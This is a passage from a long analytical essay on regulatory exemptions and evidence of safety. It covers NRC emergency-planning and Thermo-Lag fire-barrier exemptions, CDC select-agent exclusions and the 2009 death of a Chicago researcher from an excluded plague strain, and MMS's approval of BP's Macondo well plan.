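A critic might also object to the harm that the NRC chose to count. NUREG-2161, a later NRC study, examined earthquake damage to the pool at a boiling-water reactor. The NRC concluded from both studies that an accident with fuel that has cooled for a long time has little potential to cause early deaths off site, even without the formal plans, but that "other consequences can be extensive". Those would presumably include contaminated land and long absences from home. Contamination is a serious worry with spent-fuel pools, but it weighs less against the exemption because an evacuation plan moves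 people away from radioactive material and can't keep it off their land. Owners can reduce that danger by moving old fuel from the pool to dry storage.

In July 2020 the commissioners approved one of these exemptions for Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though one member, Jeff Baran, voted against it. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020) reported that another commissioner, Christopher Hanson, had counted 18 similar exemptions for closed plants elsewhere.

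### Turning the exemption into a rule

After 18 similar exemptions, the special circumstance used to justify them has become common. Every closed reactor eventually meets the ten-hour criterion, and each owner has to submit the same kind of calculation to get an exemption from rules meant for plants with fuel in the reactor. The NRC began work on a general rule in December 2014, the day after Vermont Yankee shut down. The staff's final text would reduce emergency planning in four levels as a plant's hazard declines. A plant would enter the second level when its fuel could no longer reach ignition temperature within ten hours under adiabatic conditions. Under this rule, owners would no longer need NRC exemptions to change their emergency plans during decommissioning.

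The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows how slowly the rulemaking has moved. The agency published a proposed rule in March 2022, and its staff submitted the final version for approval in January 2024. In February 2026 the NRC still listed it as unpublished, with an estimated publication date of August 31. Until the rule takes effect, the regulations for operating reactors still apply to closed ones, and section 50.12 remains the way to get an exemption from them.

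The NRC's leaders would like to rely less on exemptions. In July 2026 the agency proposed a much broader rewrite of its reactor rules, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable", as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One Rule* reported. Meanwhile, the NRC has made them quicker to grant. It published an environmental assessment before exempting Vermont Yankee. Under a rule that took effect on April 29, 2026, however, exemptions from emergency-planning and fire-protection requirements can qualify to proceed without one, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*.

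A general rule based on the ten-hour criterion would save much paperwork and lose little information, because each plant would still have to do the calculation. It would also make the NRC's judgment that ten hours is enough part of the regulations, so nobody would have to justify that figure again for a particular plant and the roads around it.

### Thermo-Lag and the rating nobody could confirm

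Reactors have duplicate sets of equipment for shutting down safely, and the NRC's fire rules are meant to stop one fire from destroying both. Where the cables of both sets run through the same area, the owner may separate them with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours, or enclose one set's cables in a one-hour barrier and add fire detectors and automatic sprinklers. In the early 1990s, many of these barriers were made of Thermo-Lag 330-1, a product of Thermal Science, Inc.

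Fire ratings of this kind come from furnace tests. A laboratory builds a short section of cable tray or conduit (a metal pipe for cables), covers it with the barrier material and heats it along a standard temperature curve. If the cables inside are undamaged after an hour, the barrier gets a one-hour rating. The test covers only that specimen, so a plant owner has to assume that the barriers in the plant will perform the same way. That assumption may be wrong if the plant's tray is wider than the tested one, or if the plant's workers sealed the joints differently.

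NRC staff had reviewed and accepted Thermo-Lag, but the barriers failed when Gulf States Utilities ran its own fire tests of the material on wide aluminium cable trays. The NRC warned other plant owners in August 1991, and in December it warned them about deficiencies in the installation procedures supplied by the vendor, Thermal Science. By February 1992 a task force was investigating the vendor and interviewing people about the barrier's technical problems, according to Ulle's report to the task force's chairman, *Report on Technical Issues Related to the Thermo-Lag Fire Barrier System* (1992).

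A special NRC review team examined the vendor's documents and test reports and visited five operating reactors. In April 1992 it concluded that the fire ratings of Thermo-Lag were "indeterminate". The evidence didn't establish how long the barriers would last, though the team had not shown that they would fail. The team reached the same conclusion about the figures for how much current the wrapped cables could safely carry, a limit that depends on the wrapping because it traps heat from the cables. It also found that some plant owners had not adequately reviewed the test results they relied on for fire protection.

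In June more barriers failed, this time in tests for the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, and the NRC asked every owner to identify where it had installed the material. At a briefing the next month, NRC staff told the commissioners that the review team still believed the barriers would give some protection (NRC, 1992).

The NRC's Inspector General, its internal investigator, examined how the staff had come to accept Thermo-Lag and found that the agency had responded inadequately to the problem, according to the trade journal ENR's *NRC criticized for cool response to hot fire-barrier issue*. In August 1992 Murley (1992), the director of the NRC's reactor office, wrote in *Planned Actions to Address the Issues from the Office of Inspector General's Report* that he agreed with the findings, based on a preliminary assessment. He listed shallow reviews of the barriers, poor follow-up when signs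 of trouble appeared, and weak involvement by management. The commissioners wanted to know whether the same weaknesses affected the agency's other reviews, and he promised to look into that.

These failures came in sequence, and each party seems to have relied on the one before it. Thermal Science supplied test reports, some owners accepted them without adequate review, and the NRC's own review was shallow. A report can look normal even when the test specimen was unrepresentative, so someone who doubted the rating could have read the reports and still missed the problem. A vendor that pays for its own tests has an interest in how the laboratory builds the specimen. Plant owners also had an interest in the material because they had already bought and installed it, but they needed to know what would happen in their own plants, and their tests exposed the problem.

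### What it cost to check

In August 1992 TU Electric, which owned Comanche Peak, sponsored another series of one-hour tests at the Omega Point laboratory. According to the NRC, the company designed its specimens to duplicate barriers already in the plant, and plant workers built them from material in stock. This makes the test results more relevant to the installed barriers, although the owner still chose which barriers to copy.

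The NRC also decided to run its own tests. Under Murley's plan, Sandia National Laboratories would burn three full-scale specimens and run one test of electrical capacity for $850,000. Trained installers would build the specimens to the vendor's 1985 instructions. For another $100,000, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would help to design the programme and analyse the industry's results. The NRC expected to spend about seven staff-years on all the technical problems. An engineer with the fuel's records and a computer can independently check the ten-hour calculation, but for Thermo-Lag the NRC budgeted $950,000 for contractors and could still burn only a few of the many arrangements that owners had built.

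The NRC also had to determine whether the barrier material itself could burn. Its *Information Notice No. 92-82* (1992) describes NIST tests of this. In *Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation Comments on Correspondence of February 25, 1994* (1994), a reply to a campaigner's letter, the staff agreed that the question was still open.

The NRC let the plants keep running during the testing because it judged that temporary precautions were adequate and that Thermo-Lag posed no immediate threat to the public. Murley gave sensible reasons for this view: the areas most important for safe shutdown usually contain little that can burn, a real fire would heat up more slowly than the test furnace, and most areas have other means of detecting and putting out a fire. But the fire rules require a rated barrier so that safety doesn't depend on such arguments.

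Replacing a barrier already installed around live cables is also slow. In April 1998, almost six years after the NRC's bulletin, the owner of the Crystal River plant in Florida was still revising its schedule for fire-protection work, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

### Turkey Point asks for less

Florida Power & Light tried a different approach at its Turkey Point plant. In June 1994 the plant's vice president asked the NRC to accept Thermo-Lag barriers rated for only 30 minutes in 25 outdoor zones, provided that the barriers stood at least 50 feet from any major fixed source of fuel, such as a transformer or an oil reservoir (Plunkett, 1994, *Request for Exemption*). By asking for less, the company avoided a question it could not easily settle, as RIES did when it cut its injection rate at Romulus.

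Plunkett relied on a 1982 D.C. Circuit decision, *Connecticut Light & Power v. NRC*, which held that a company could depart from the prescribed fire protection "if the company can prove that another method works as well", given the fire hazards at its plant. Section 50.12 therefore works as an equivalence test for fire barriers, although its text requires only that the risk not be undue. The company compared its outdoor barriers with the simple heat shields that the NRC already allowed inside reactor containment buildings, which are also large open spaces.

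The company also cited cost as a special circumstance. It had spent more than $10 million on outdoor barriers and expected to spend about $5 million more to upgrade them. Plunkett argued that when the NRC wrote the fire rules, it had not expected owners to pay twice because a material they had reasonably trusted turned out to be inadequate. This argument may well be fair to the company, but it has no bearing on whether the barriers would withstand a fire.

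The safety argument was that a fire outdoors is less dangerous to cables because hot gas doesn't collect under a ceiling and the heat disperses. Plunkett's worst case was a spill of 20 gallons of flammable liquid over about 15 square feet. He said it would burn for less than 15 minutes, so a 30-minute barrier in the flames would have a safety factor of two. The burn time can be checked with a simple calculation. The liquid would be about two inches deep, and a pool of petrol that size burns down by very roughly a sixth of an inch a minute, which gives 12 or 13 minutes. A heavier oil would burn more slowly and might last 20 minutes, so the safety margin depends on the type of liquid spilled.

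Other parts of the argument depend on the company's definitions. Pipes carrying lubricating oil run through some of the same areas, but Plunkett did not count them as a major source of fuel, so barriers could stand within 50 feet of them. His reasons included an outer pipe around the high-pressure line to catch leaks, and sprinklers above the piping. An NRC reviewer could walk round the plant and judge whether those reasons were good enough.

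Plunkett's safety factor of two is the barrier's 30-minute rating divided by the fire's duration. The duration comes from physics, but the rating came from test results and an industry guide for applying them to barriers in the plant. A lower rating requires less of the material, so an error is less likely to matter. But if the test specimens were better built than the barriers at Turkey Point, the true factor is less than two, and calculating how the liquid burns would not reveal that.

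## Weakened pathogens excluded from biosecurity rules

American laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins must follow federal biosecurity rules, but the government can exclude a strain that is too weak to pose a severe threat. An exclusion applies wherever the strain is used, whereas the exemptions at Romulus and Vermont Yankee each covered one site. Evidence from one laboratory can therefore lead the government to lift the rules on that strain for every laboratory in the country. In 2009 a researcher in Chicago died of an infection with an excluded strain of the plague bacterium, although tests after his death found the strain as weak as before.

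### What a laboratory has to show

Under a 2002 law on bioterrorism, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps a list of "select agents", the organisms and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health, including those that cause plague, smallpox and Ebola. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the Federal Select Agent Program with the Department of Agriculture, which shares responsibility for agents that also threaten animals.

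*HHS select agents and toxins* (42 CFR 73.3) allows HHS to exclude a weakened strain, or a toxin modified to be less potent, if it "does not pose a severe threat to public health and safety". Section 73.4 sets the same test for agents that threaten both people and animals. Like the NRC's undue-risk test, this test requires HHS to judge how much danger is tolerable. A strain that occasionally makes somebody ill could still be excluded.

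Any person or organisation may apply in writing to have a weakened strain excluded from the select agent rules, with supporting scientific information. The strain remains under the full rules until the Federal Select Agent Program grants the request. Most applicants are universities, which want to study a pathogen without the expense of complying with the rules.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Exclusion Guidance Document* lists what a request should contain. The applicant should describe the genetic changes that weaken the strain, show that the strain has a history of not causing disease in people or suitable animals, and supply measurements from animal tests. The applicant should also report how often the changes reverse on their own and how hard it would be for someone to reverse them on purpose. The application therefore covers possible misuse, whereas the NRC considered sabotage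 separately when it exempted Vermont Yankee. None of the listed items concerns people who might be unusually vulnerable to the strain.

### Who checks the evidence

Requests concerning human diseases go to a committee of scientists and officials from CDC, the Food and Drug Administration, the Department of Defense and several other federal agencies. The committee recommends that CDC grant each request, refuse it or wait for more information, and the head of CDC's select agent division decides. If the strain also threatens animals, the Department of Agriculture has to agree.

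The applicant does not choose these reviewers, which is one part of independent verification. But they work from the applicant's data and published studies, and the regulation does not require anyone to repeat the tests.

In *Review of Requests to Exclude Attenuated Strains of Select Agents*, Smith, Gangadharam and colleagues, who all worked in the CDC division that decides such requests, counted 79 requests from 2003 to 2017. CDC granted 60 and refused 19, most often because the applicant had too little data on how weak the strain or toxin was. Thirteen of the approvals came in 2017 and concerned related strains with the same genetic change. Without them, the approval rate falls from 76 percent to 71 percent. Universities made 80 percent of the requests, although they were about a third of the registered organisations.

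An exclusion takes effect when the Federal Select Agent Program notifies the applicant. The Program then adds it to a public web page, *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions*, usually with a paragraph of reasons and a list of scientific papers. Outsiders can therefore read much of the evidence, but not all of it, since one entry from 2013 relies on laboratory tests marked "data not published".

The procedure gives the applicant more opportunities than it gives a critic. A refused applicant may ask HHS to reconsider and is entitled to written reasons. The section has no matching procedure for someone who thinks an exclusion was too generous, and it does not provide for public comment on a request. Exclusions also do not expire, whereas RIES must prove its case for the Romulus wells again by 2041.

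### When a strain becomes dangerous again

The main safeguard against an outdated exclusion is a clause that applies the rules again if "any manipulation" restores or increases the strain's ability to cause disease. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, the resulting organism is then subject to all of the rules, including the requirement to get approval before certain restricted experiments.

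CDC has applied the clause at least twice in recent years. In March 2023, a laboratory reported that an excluded strain of the bacterium that causes Q fever had changed spontaneously during an experiment. CDC's *Select Agent Determination concerning Coxiella burnetii Phase II, Nine Mile Strain* (2023), published that August, brought the changed form back under the rules but left the original strain excluded. CDC did not explain why it counted a spontaneous change as a "manipulation", which is not the obvious reading of the word. The broad reading makes sense because a dangerous organism poses the same risk whether it arose by accident or by design.

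The second case concerned a vaccine strain of the Junín virus, which causes Argentine hemorrhagic fever. CDC had excluded the strain in 2003 because agricultural workers in Argentina had used the vaccine safely. According to CDC's *Select Agent* (2024), the federal committee reviewed a March 2024 study that found some modified versions more harmful, and CDC decided on May 3 that those versions were select agents. It published the decision in the Federal Register on December 26, almost eight months later.

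In both cases CDC learned of the problem from scientists working with the strain. The clause depends on such people noticing a change and reporting or publishing it. It also applies only to changes in the organism, so it does not apply when a person whom the evidence did not cover is exposed to an unchanged strain.

### The death in Chicago

CDC's *Fatal Laboratory-Acquired Infection with an Attenuated Yersinia pestis Strain*, published in 2011, describes the case. The researcher, a 60-year-old man, worked at a university laboratory with a weakened plague strain that the Program had excluded in March 2003. He was last in the laboratory on September 4, 2009. Six days later he went to a clinic with a fever, aches and a cough, and a doctor suspected influenza. An ambulance took him to a hospital on September 13, and he died about 13 hours after he arrived.

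Neither the clinic nor the emergency department had recorded his occupation. On September 16 an emergency doctor learned that he had worked in a laboratory that studied select agents, and two days later the hospital narrowed the cause of the infection down to the plague bacterium or a close relative of it. Health officials offered antibiotics to his 30 coworkers and to 65 other people who had been near him or had handled his samples. They found no further infections.

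Another laboratory in the building worked with a fully dangerous plague strain, so investigators had to determine which strain had killed him. Tests identified the weakened one. CDC then checked whether it had become more dangerous, either by accident or through deliberate modification. Fewer than 3 percent of mice given the strain that killed him died, even at very high doses, and the laboratory's original stock gave the same result. By this measure the strain had not become more harmful, so the restored-harmfulness clause did not apply.

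The man's own health probably made the difference. Tests after his death found an inherited medical condition, and investigators found no evidence that he knew about it or had symptoms. CDC suggested as "one possible explanation" that the condition might have made up for the defect that normally keeps the strain weak, but it could not confirm this. The man also had diabetes, which makes bacterial infections more serious, and doctors had found a second kind of bacterium in his blood that may have contributed to his death.

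After further animal experiments, Frank, Schneewind and Shieh (2011) were more confident and described the condition's role as "probable" in a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine.

Nobody knows how the bacteria got into his body. Coworkers told investigators that he did not always wear gloves when handling the cultures, although laboratory policy required them. He had also missed some of the required safety training. Better habits might have prevented the infection, but they would not have made the strain less dangerous to him once he was infected.

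### Was the exclusion wrong?

The strain was "not known to cause illness in healthy adults", according to the university's first public statement, UChicago Medicine's *Rare infection may have caused death of Chicago scientist* (2009), and CDC had approved it for routine laboratory studies. The statement was accurate about healthy adults, but it was wrong to assume that the researcher was healthy. The researcher apparently did not know the full extent of their own health problems, and the select agent rules did not require anyone to check for them.

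There is a fairly strong case that the exclusion was a mistake. In its published reasons, the Program said the genetic change resulted in "avirulence", an inability to cause disease, without saying that this might depend on the host. It also noted that people had received such strains as live vaccines for years without significant plague-related problems. That is good evidence about most people, but it might not include rare reactions, or doctors might not have recognised them. CDC's report on the death cited animal research from the 1950s suggesting that the weakness of such strains depended partly on conditions inside the host, so a reviewer in 2003 could have asked which people might lack the usual protection.

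The legal test was whether the strain posed a severe threat to public health and safety. One laboratory worker, who probably had an unusual vulnerability, died, and investigators found no other infections. His death was a tragedy and a serious matter for his employer, but it is weak evidence of a severe threat to the public. The exclusion was probably right under that test, though it was narrower than the word "avirulence" suggested.

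CDC's later decisions support this reading of the test. In 2014 the Program excluded a relative of the bacterium that causes tularemia. It acknowledged in the entry that this relative can make people ill, though very rarely, and that most of those patients have weakened immune systems or other health problems. The Program evidently did not think a known danger to vulnerable people ruled out an exclusion.

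CDC took a similar view when it considered removing three species of *Brucella* from the list altogether. One commenter objected that clinical laboratories reported more laboratory-acquired infections from *Brucella* than from any other pathogen. CDC replied in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) that the infection is rarely fatal, rarely spreads between people and is treatable. The removal took effect in January 2025.

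The guidance for exclusions has no item on vulnerable populations, so an applicant can answer every question without mentioning anyone but the ordinary host. This is in some tension with the 2002 law, which says HHS may consider "the needs of children and other vulnerable populations" when it decides what belongs on the list. CDC also considers the vulnerability of special populations in its regular reviews of the list.

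### What changed, and the rules in 2026

CDC responded mainly with advice to laboratories. It recommended at least biosafety level 2 practices, the second of four levels of laboratory precaution, for work with weakened plague strains. It also advised managers to make sure staff follow these practices, safety committees to watch for unexplained illness among workers, and doctors to ask patients about their jobs. Frank and colleagues added that researchers who work with this family of bacteria "may choose" to find out whether they carry the condition. Leaving the decision to workers protects their medical privacy but doesn't help those who never take the test.

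The exclusion itself did not change. As of 2026, the entry for the plague strain still has its 2003 date. It explains how to confirm that a strain qualifies but does not mention that one of the qualifying strains has killed a researcher. The Program can amend entries, and it added warnings to those for Q fever and Junín after strains changed.

The kind of evidence that applicants submit has not changed much either. The Federal Select Agent Program (2013) first published its guidance for applicants four years after the death, and has not added a question about vulnerable people in later revisions. In 2016 and 2019 it excluded two more weakened plague strains, citing experiments in which every mouse survived high doses. Those strains may well be safer than the one in Chicago. But nearly all the mice survived that one too, so tests in ordinary mice cannot rule out that a strain could kill a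 vulnerable person.

As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still includes the severe-threat test, the written decision, the public listing and the restored-harmfulness clause. Registered laboratories now file their requests and answer reviewers' questions through an online system announced in the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024). An excluded strain is still subject to any other applicable rules, such as the National Institutes of Health's research guidelines.

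However, an exclusion lifts the reporting duties in the select agent rules. These rules require a laboratory to tell the Program if an accident exposes a worker to a select agent, but not if the strain is excluded. The Program therefore loses a routine source of information about whether its exclusions are sound. In 2009, the news came from the hospital and the city health department after a man had died.

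### Harmless to whom?

Whether a weakened strain causes disease depends on the person it infects as well as on the strain's genetic change, which a laboratory can test for. The harmlessness of other things that people call harmless by nature also depends on circumstances. Evidence of safety covers the thing as it was tested, under the conditions the testers assumed, and can stop applying if either changes. The Q fever strain itself changed, as an AI model may when someone alters it after its assessment. In the Chicago case, the strain stayed the same but the host was different.

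Regulators can address the second problem by requiring applicants to state their assumptions about the surroundings. Article 4 of Seveso III partly does this by requiring the assessment to include reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions. For pathogens, the Program could ask each applicant which hosts its evidence covers and which medical conditions might remove the protection. The answer would often be uncertain, and an applicant could not test for every rare condition. But the 2014 entry shows that the Program can exclude a strain and name the people it may still harm. A similar sentence in the plague entry would let laboratory managers warn their staff.

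## The Macondo well and the blowout plan that was not required

In April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosions and fire killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it, and oil poured into the Gulf for 87 days. A year earlier the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, had approved BP's plan for the well. It had not required BP to describe a possible blowout, and it had not carried out a detailed environmental review of the site. Both exemptions applied to the type of operation BP proposed, so unlike the operators at Romulus and Vermont Yankee, BP did not have to justify them with evidence about its own site.

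### What BP told the agency

BP's *Initial Exploration Plan* (2009) covers two exploratory wells in almost 5,000 feet of water. MMS received the plan on February 23 and approved it on April 6.

One item in an exploration plan (EP) is a blowout scenario, which describes the blowout that would release the most oil. BP wrote that a scenario "is not required for the operations proposed in this EP". MMS told operators in periodic notices what their plans had to contain. BP cited a 2008 notice for its map of the well locations, but it cited none for omitting the scenario and gave no reason specific to Macondo, so it was apparently relying on a general exemption. It used the same wording to leave out a model of where spilled oil would drift, a discussion of how it would respond to a spill, and a description of measures to protect marine life.

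The plan is thorough on other subjects. BP commissioned a seabed survey, looked for shipwrecks and ranked the risk of shallow gas layer by layer. MMS evidently read that part, since its approval letter warned BP about shallow gas. President Obama later set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate the disaster. According to its *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), MMS routinely reviewed predictions about shallow hazards but not predictions about the deeper rock.

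BP could leave out the blowout scenario without calculating anything, but it had to do a calculation to avoid modelling the rig's exhaust fumes. MMS exempted projects from modelling if their emissions stayed below an allowance that rose with distance from land. For BP's well, 48 miles out, the allowance was 1,598 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (33.3 tons per mile), and BP expected to emit 1,327 tons.

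The plan that MMS approved also gave inconsistent distances from the site to land: 48 miles on one page, 49 on another and 190 on two more. In the section on oil spills, BP described the work as within ten miles of the coast. At ten miles, the emissions allowance would have been 333 tons, and BP would have exceeded it. The worksheet used 48 miles, so the error did not affect that calculation.

### Unlikely, and no significant harm

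BP wrote repeatedly that a spill was unlikely. It expected fish to survive a spill in open water, and it expected no significant harm to beaches or wetlands because of the distance to shore and its own ability to respond. BP supported its claim about the coast with historical spill data and drift calculations from a general environmental study that the regulator, MMS, had produced in 2002, not from an analysis of the Macondo well.

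Bromwich, the head of the new safety agency, told Congress that an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil had been released (*Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*, 2011). A court later settled on a lower figure of more than 3 million. Oil reached beaches and marshes along the Gulf coast.

The plan does include BP's worst-case estimate that an uncontrolled blowout at Macondo could release 162,000 barrels a day. BP's regional spill response plan, which MMS had approved in November 2008, assumed 300,000 barrels a day from a well elsewhere. Because the Macondo figure was smaller, BP certified that it could respond to a worst-case spill "to the maximum extent practicable".

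Spread over 87 days, 4.9 million barrels is about 56,000 a day, roughly a third of the flow that BP had certified it could respond to. BP's estimate of the flow was therefore suitably pessimistic for a bounding analysis, but its claim that it could respond had no similar support. In the certificate, BP compared two volumes of oil with each other but not with the amount the clean-up contractors could collect. The exploration plan names those contractors and the ports where they kept equipment, but doesn't give their capacity. BP also gave no estimate of how long a blowout might last. At 162,000 barrels a day, an 87-day blowout would have released 14 million barrels.

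### The review that each study left to another

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. A categorical exclusion lets an agency skip the study for a type of action it has already found to have no significant effect in normal circumstances. Jaclyn Lopez, writing in Ecology Law Quarterly, found that MMS used categorical exclusions for BP's initial and revised exploration plans and for its permit to drill.

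MMS had already prepared one environmental study for its five-year leasing programme, another for a group of lease sales and a shorter one for the sale that included Macondo. The White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which reviewed the Macondo permits after the spill, explained that agencies may generally rely on such earlier, broader studies. The practice is sensible for facts that many wells share, such as the currents in the Gulf.

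It works badly if nobody has studied the accident at any stage. *Heads in sand, oil in water* (2010), posted on the environmental law blog Legal Planet while the well was still flowing, objected that the broad studies contained only a minimal and optimistic analysis of spills, and that MMS then used them to justify doing no spill analysis for the site. *New NEPA procedures for offshore drilling* (2010), also on Legal Planet, described an earlier MMS assessment, from 2000, that had a "robust" discussion of how hard a deepwater blowout would be to deal with. The agency left that discussion out of its later studies of the leasing programme and the lease sales.

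Exempting a whole class can be reasonable if there is a good test for membership, such as the ten-hour calculation in the NRC's planned rule for closed reactors. BP did not have to prove anything about the chance of a blowout at Macondo, so MMS had no evidence on that point to assess.

### Would the rams cut the pipe?

The last defence against a blowout at Macondo was the blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves on the seabed. MMS required it to include a blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cuts the drill pipe and seals the well. No one could judge this preventer from the exploration plan, because BP had named a different rig in the plan and had to replace it after a hurricane.

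There was some evidence that the blades worked. When the Deepwater Horizon entered service, they cut a pipe of the same thickness and weight as the one later recovered from Macondo, and they cut pipe again in 2003, according to the National Commission's lawyers. The crew regularly tested whether the ram would close and hold pressure, but those tests didn't involve cutting anything. The ram held 15,000 pounds per square inch (psi) before the crew lowered it to the seabed. MMS then allowed BP to use lower pressures, and some later tests went no higher than 914 psi. Testing at lower pressures was normal in the industry, and BP probably wanted to reduce wear, but such tests can't show that a ram would hold back a blowout.

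MMS had reasons to ask for more. A study it published in 2001 recommended two blind shear rams on every preventer, because a ram cannot cut the thick joints between lengths of pipe. If one ram closed on a joint, the other would close on ordinary pipe. MMS never adopted the recommendation, and the Deepwater Horizon's preventer had only one blind shear ram. In 2002 West Engineering Services, a drilling consultancy, studied six rams for MMS under operating conditions, and only three cut the pipe. West also found that operators often did not know how their rams would perform at high pressure.

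The preventer was also overdue for inspection. MMS required operators to take these devices apart and inspect them every three to five years, but the main parts of this one had last been certified in December 2000. MMS inspected the rig on April 1, 2010, but did not mention the problem, which had no entry on the inspectors' checklist.

At Macondo the ram failed because the pipe was in the wrong place. Deep Sea News' *BOEMRE Final Report on Deepwater Horizon* quotes a federal panel's conclusion that the pipe lay near the wall of the well, outside the reach of the blades. The engineering firm DNV examined the recovered preventer and concluded that pressure had buckled the pipe and pushed it off centre, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011). Bill Ambrose of Transocean, which owned the rig, said in a 2011 article on the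 shipping news site gCaptain that the ram was not designed to cut off a flowing well. He compared the attempt to snipping a fire hose with scissors.

If Ambrose was right, the successful cuts could not have shown that the ram would work in the emergency people were relying on it to handle. The fire tests of Thermo-Lag had a similar weakness.

### Forty words and ninety minutes

BP also asked MMS for individual departures from its rules. MMS had an equivalence test for these departures, much like the one for hazardous-materials permits. The operator's alternative had to provide a level of safety that "equals or surpasses current MMS requirements".

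On April 16, 2010, four days before the blowout, BP was preparing to seal the well and leave it until it was ready to produce oil. The rules required a cement plug no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. BP asked to set it at about 3,000 feet and gave a 40-word explanation. It said the extra depth would protect the part of the wellhead where it planned to install a locking device, and that it would use a longer plug to compensate. MMS agreed in less than 90 minutes. The official who approved the request told the National Commission's lawyers that he had spoken to BP and thought it useful to install the device at that stage. He admitted that he had no training or expertise in such devices.

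The longer plug was BP's only argument about equivalence, and it didn't address the main danger. To set a plug that deep in seawater, the crew first had to remove a lot of heavy drilling mud, whose weight helps hold oil and gas down. Until the plug was in place, the well would depend on the cement at the bottom, which had failed. A pressure test revealed the leak, but the crew misread the result. BP had told MMS that it would run this test, but no regulation required one or explained how to do it.

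### One engineer and several hundred permits

The MMS office in New Orleans handled 25 to 30 percent of all drilling permits for the Gulf. One drilling engineer reviewed them all, several hundred a year. MMS staff told the commission's lawyers that they rarely questioned what operators wrote and could not remember the agency ever rejecting an application because its predictions about the rock looked doubtful.

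The applications for the last section of the well show how little this review could catch. The only cementing rule that MMS staff routinely enforced required cement to reach at least 500 feet above the highest layer containing oil or gas. BP did not state where that layer was, and in three applications on April 14 and 15 it listed about 26 barrels of cement, far too little to meet the rule. MMS approved all three. The figure was a clerical error that did not affect the well, since BP planned to pump 60 barrels, but an engineer checking that rule should have noticed it.

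MMS sometimes refused requests. In March 2010, for example, it rejected one to postpone a test of the blowout preventer. Its staff noticed some risks in the well's design but did not suggest changes, because they saw their job as checking compliance. One staff member feared he would be held responsible if his advice caused problems.

MMS also collected the government's revenue from offshore oil. The National Commission concluded that this gave the agency a financial incentive to promote drilling, and that the agency lacked the money, training and experience in petroleum engineering to regulate drilling in deep water. The commission's lawyers looked for ethical lapses that might have contributed to the blowout and found none, but the conflict of interest could still have influenced budgets and priorities without any official behaving improperly.

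Nobody properly examined the cement figures or the request for a deeper plug, and hiring more engineers would have helped with both. But it would not have produced a blowout scenario, because BP was not required to write one. Moving revenue collection to another agency would have removed a reason to hurry, but the New Orleans office would still have had only one engineer.

### The good record in deep water

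MMS's defenders could reply that companies had drilled in the Gulf for decades and that no earlier U.S. offshore spill had been as large as Macondo's. Given that record, requiring a detailed blowout scenario for every exploratory well could look like a waste of effort.

A record without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the chance of a rare one, and this record looked good only if one ignored less serious accidents. Between 1992 and 2002, operators lost control of 34 wells in US federal waters. In 19 of those, oil, gas or water had escaped around the well's steel lining in connection with cementing, the job that later went wrong at Macondo. MMS raised this problem with an industry working group in 2000.

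A closer warning came in December 2009. The crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, tested a barrier and thought it was sound, then replaced the heavy mud with seawater. The barrier failed and gas entered the well, but the crew closed it in time, so a count of major spills would not include the incident. Transocean posted a warning on an online system that the Deepwater Horizon's crew could use, but the National Commission's lawyers found no sign that any of them saw it.

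The record also came partly from easier wells. West found that pipe is harder to cut in deep water, because operators use stronger pipe and the pressures are higher. Yet most MMS rules were the same at every depth. To suit deepwater work, MMS staff routinely granted exemptions, mostly from blowout preventer tests.

A better defence is that the scenario would not have prevented the accident. The commission's lawyers blamed poor management at BP and its contractors, and thought extra inspectors on the rig would not have stopped the blowout. They are probably right, and a written scenario would have done even less to keep the cement from failing. The exemption probably did more to prolong the spill than to cause it, because a scenario might have made BP work out in advance how to stop oil flowing from a well under 5,000 feet of water, and how long that would take.

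### The reforms, and what remains of them in 2026

A few weeks after the blowout, the Interior Department recommended backup systems in blowout preventers and a temporary halt to some drilling. It later required the pressure test that the Macondo crew had misread. The new regulator told operators to describe a worst-case blowout in their exploration plans. It was doing its own environmental assessments of drilling sites by October 2011, when it approved BP's first exploration plan since the disaster, according to the Los Angeles Times article *BP wins OK for exploration plan in Gulf of Mexico* (2011).

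LLOG, which later drilled into the Macondo block, had to supply the kind of blowout estimate that BP had left out. Hart Energy's *LLOG eyes Macondo block well* reported that the company expected a worst-case blowout to last 109 days and release 2.23 million barrels. The environmental group Oceana complained in its *Offshore Drilling Safety Report* (2011) that the government had set no standard for judging the newly required information, and that officials therefore approved plans for being complete.

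The government still asks for these estimates. In February 2026, BP added a requested worst-case table to its *Supplemental Development Operations Coordination Document* (2026), a plan for a well in another part of the Gulf.

The Interior Department also broke up MMS. It moved revenue collection to a separate office in 2010, then split the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. On July 10, 2026, it recombined the two bureaus. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection separate and states that the rules on well control, blowout preventers and independent third-party verification "remain in full force and effect", though this is the department's own description, in a document defending the merger.

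The department argues that Macondo resulted mainly from company failures, not from how MMS was organised. That agrees with what the commission's lawyers wrote about the immediate causes but leaves out the commission's criticism of MMS. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists have said the merger reverses key reforms. Keeping revenue separate deals with the conflict the commission described most directly. However, the officials who decide whether a well is safe will again work for the agency that leases the seabed, and its director may want to lease more of it.

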